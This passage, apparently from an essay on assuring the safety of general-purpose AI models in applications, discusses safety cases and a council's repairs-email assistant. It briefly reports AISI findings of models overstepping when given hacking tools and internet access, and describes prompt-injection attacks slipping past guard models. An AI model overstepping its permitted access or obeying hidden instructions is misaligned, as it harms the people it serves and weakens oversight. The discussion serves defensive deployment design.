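Neither side needs the other's confidential information. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context", because the supplier doesn't know which vehicle it will be used in. Railway engineers call the conditions "safety-related application conditions" and supply them with the part.

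Safety cases can be extended to machine learning when the component has one defined job. The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, builds a safety case starting from the component's safety requirements and a description of where the system will operate. A general-purpose model has no such starting point, since the vendor sells it for drafting letters, writing code and many other jobs.

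Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine developers' safety cases, and call for research on combining evidence about models, hardware and governance into a safety case for the whole company. But a safety case built on evidence that a company manages catastrophic risks well would not give the council the guarantee it needs about repairs.

Suppose the council tries to write that guarantee itself, with G as "the model never requests a booking that the system prompt forbids". The vendor has only measured how often its models did something similar in its own tests, and is unlikely to guarantee the result.

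The conditions are no easier to check. A might be "the input is an ordinary repairs email", but no instrument measures whether an email is ordinary the way a thermometer measures temperature. The council can limit an email's length and block certain attachments, but it can't show that the next email contains no unusual combination of words that makes the model fail, because nobody has a list of those combinations.

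Even reliable guarantees about separate parts might not amount to a guarantee about the whole application. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat but enables harm when software links many tool calls together. The combined failure rate also depends on whether the parts fail independently. If the assistant obeys a hidden instruction in 1% of attacks and a guard model misses 1%, both fail in 0.01% of attacks, provided their failures are independent. If they tend to fail on the same attacks, the figure could be close to 1%.

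The engineers' method works better when the council relies on the model for very little. In the form-filling design described earlier, the model chooses one of 30 fault types and one of three urgency levels, which makes 90 combinations. The council's code can reject anything else, so whatever the email contains, the code will act only on one of these 90. Without the vendor's evidence, the council can enforce this limit, test all 90 combinations, check the date field separately, and show that none of the combinations leads to a payment above £200 without approval.

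AISI's results can help integrators set conditions of use. AISI found models overstepping when they had a hard task, hacking tools and a route to the internet. Even without knowing how often such a model would overstep, a cautious integrator would make "no open internet access" a condition of using it and enforce this in the network settings.

The 90 combinations still include "gas leak, not urgent". The council's code can't reject that choice in every case without understanding the email, which is the model's job. A vendor could help by offering a guarantee for this one task: the share of gas reports in English emails that a named version misses, the kinds of email the figure covers, and a promise to tell customers if the figure changes. An independent evaluator could check the figure on emails the vendor had never seen. This would be a much narrower claim than saying the model is safe,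 and the council could compare its tenants' emails with those in the test.
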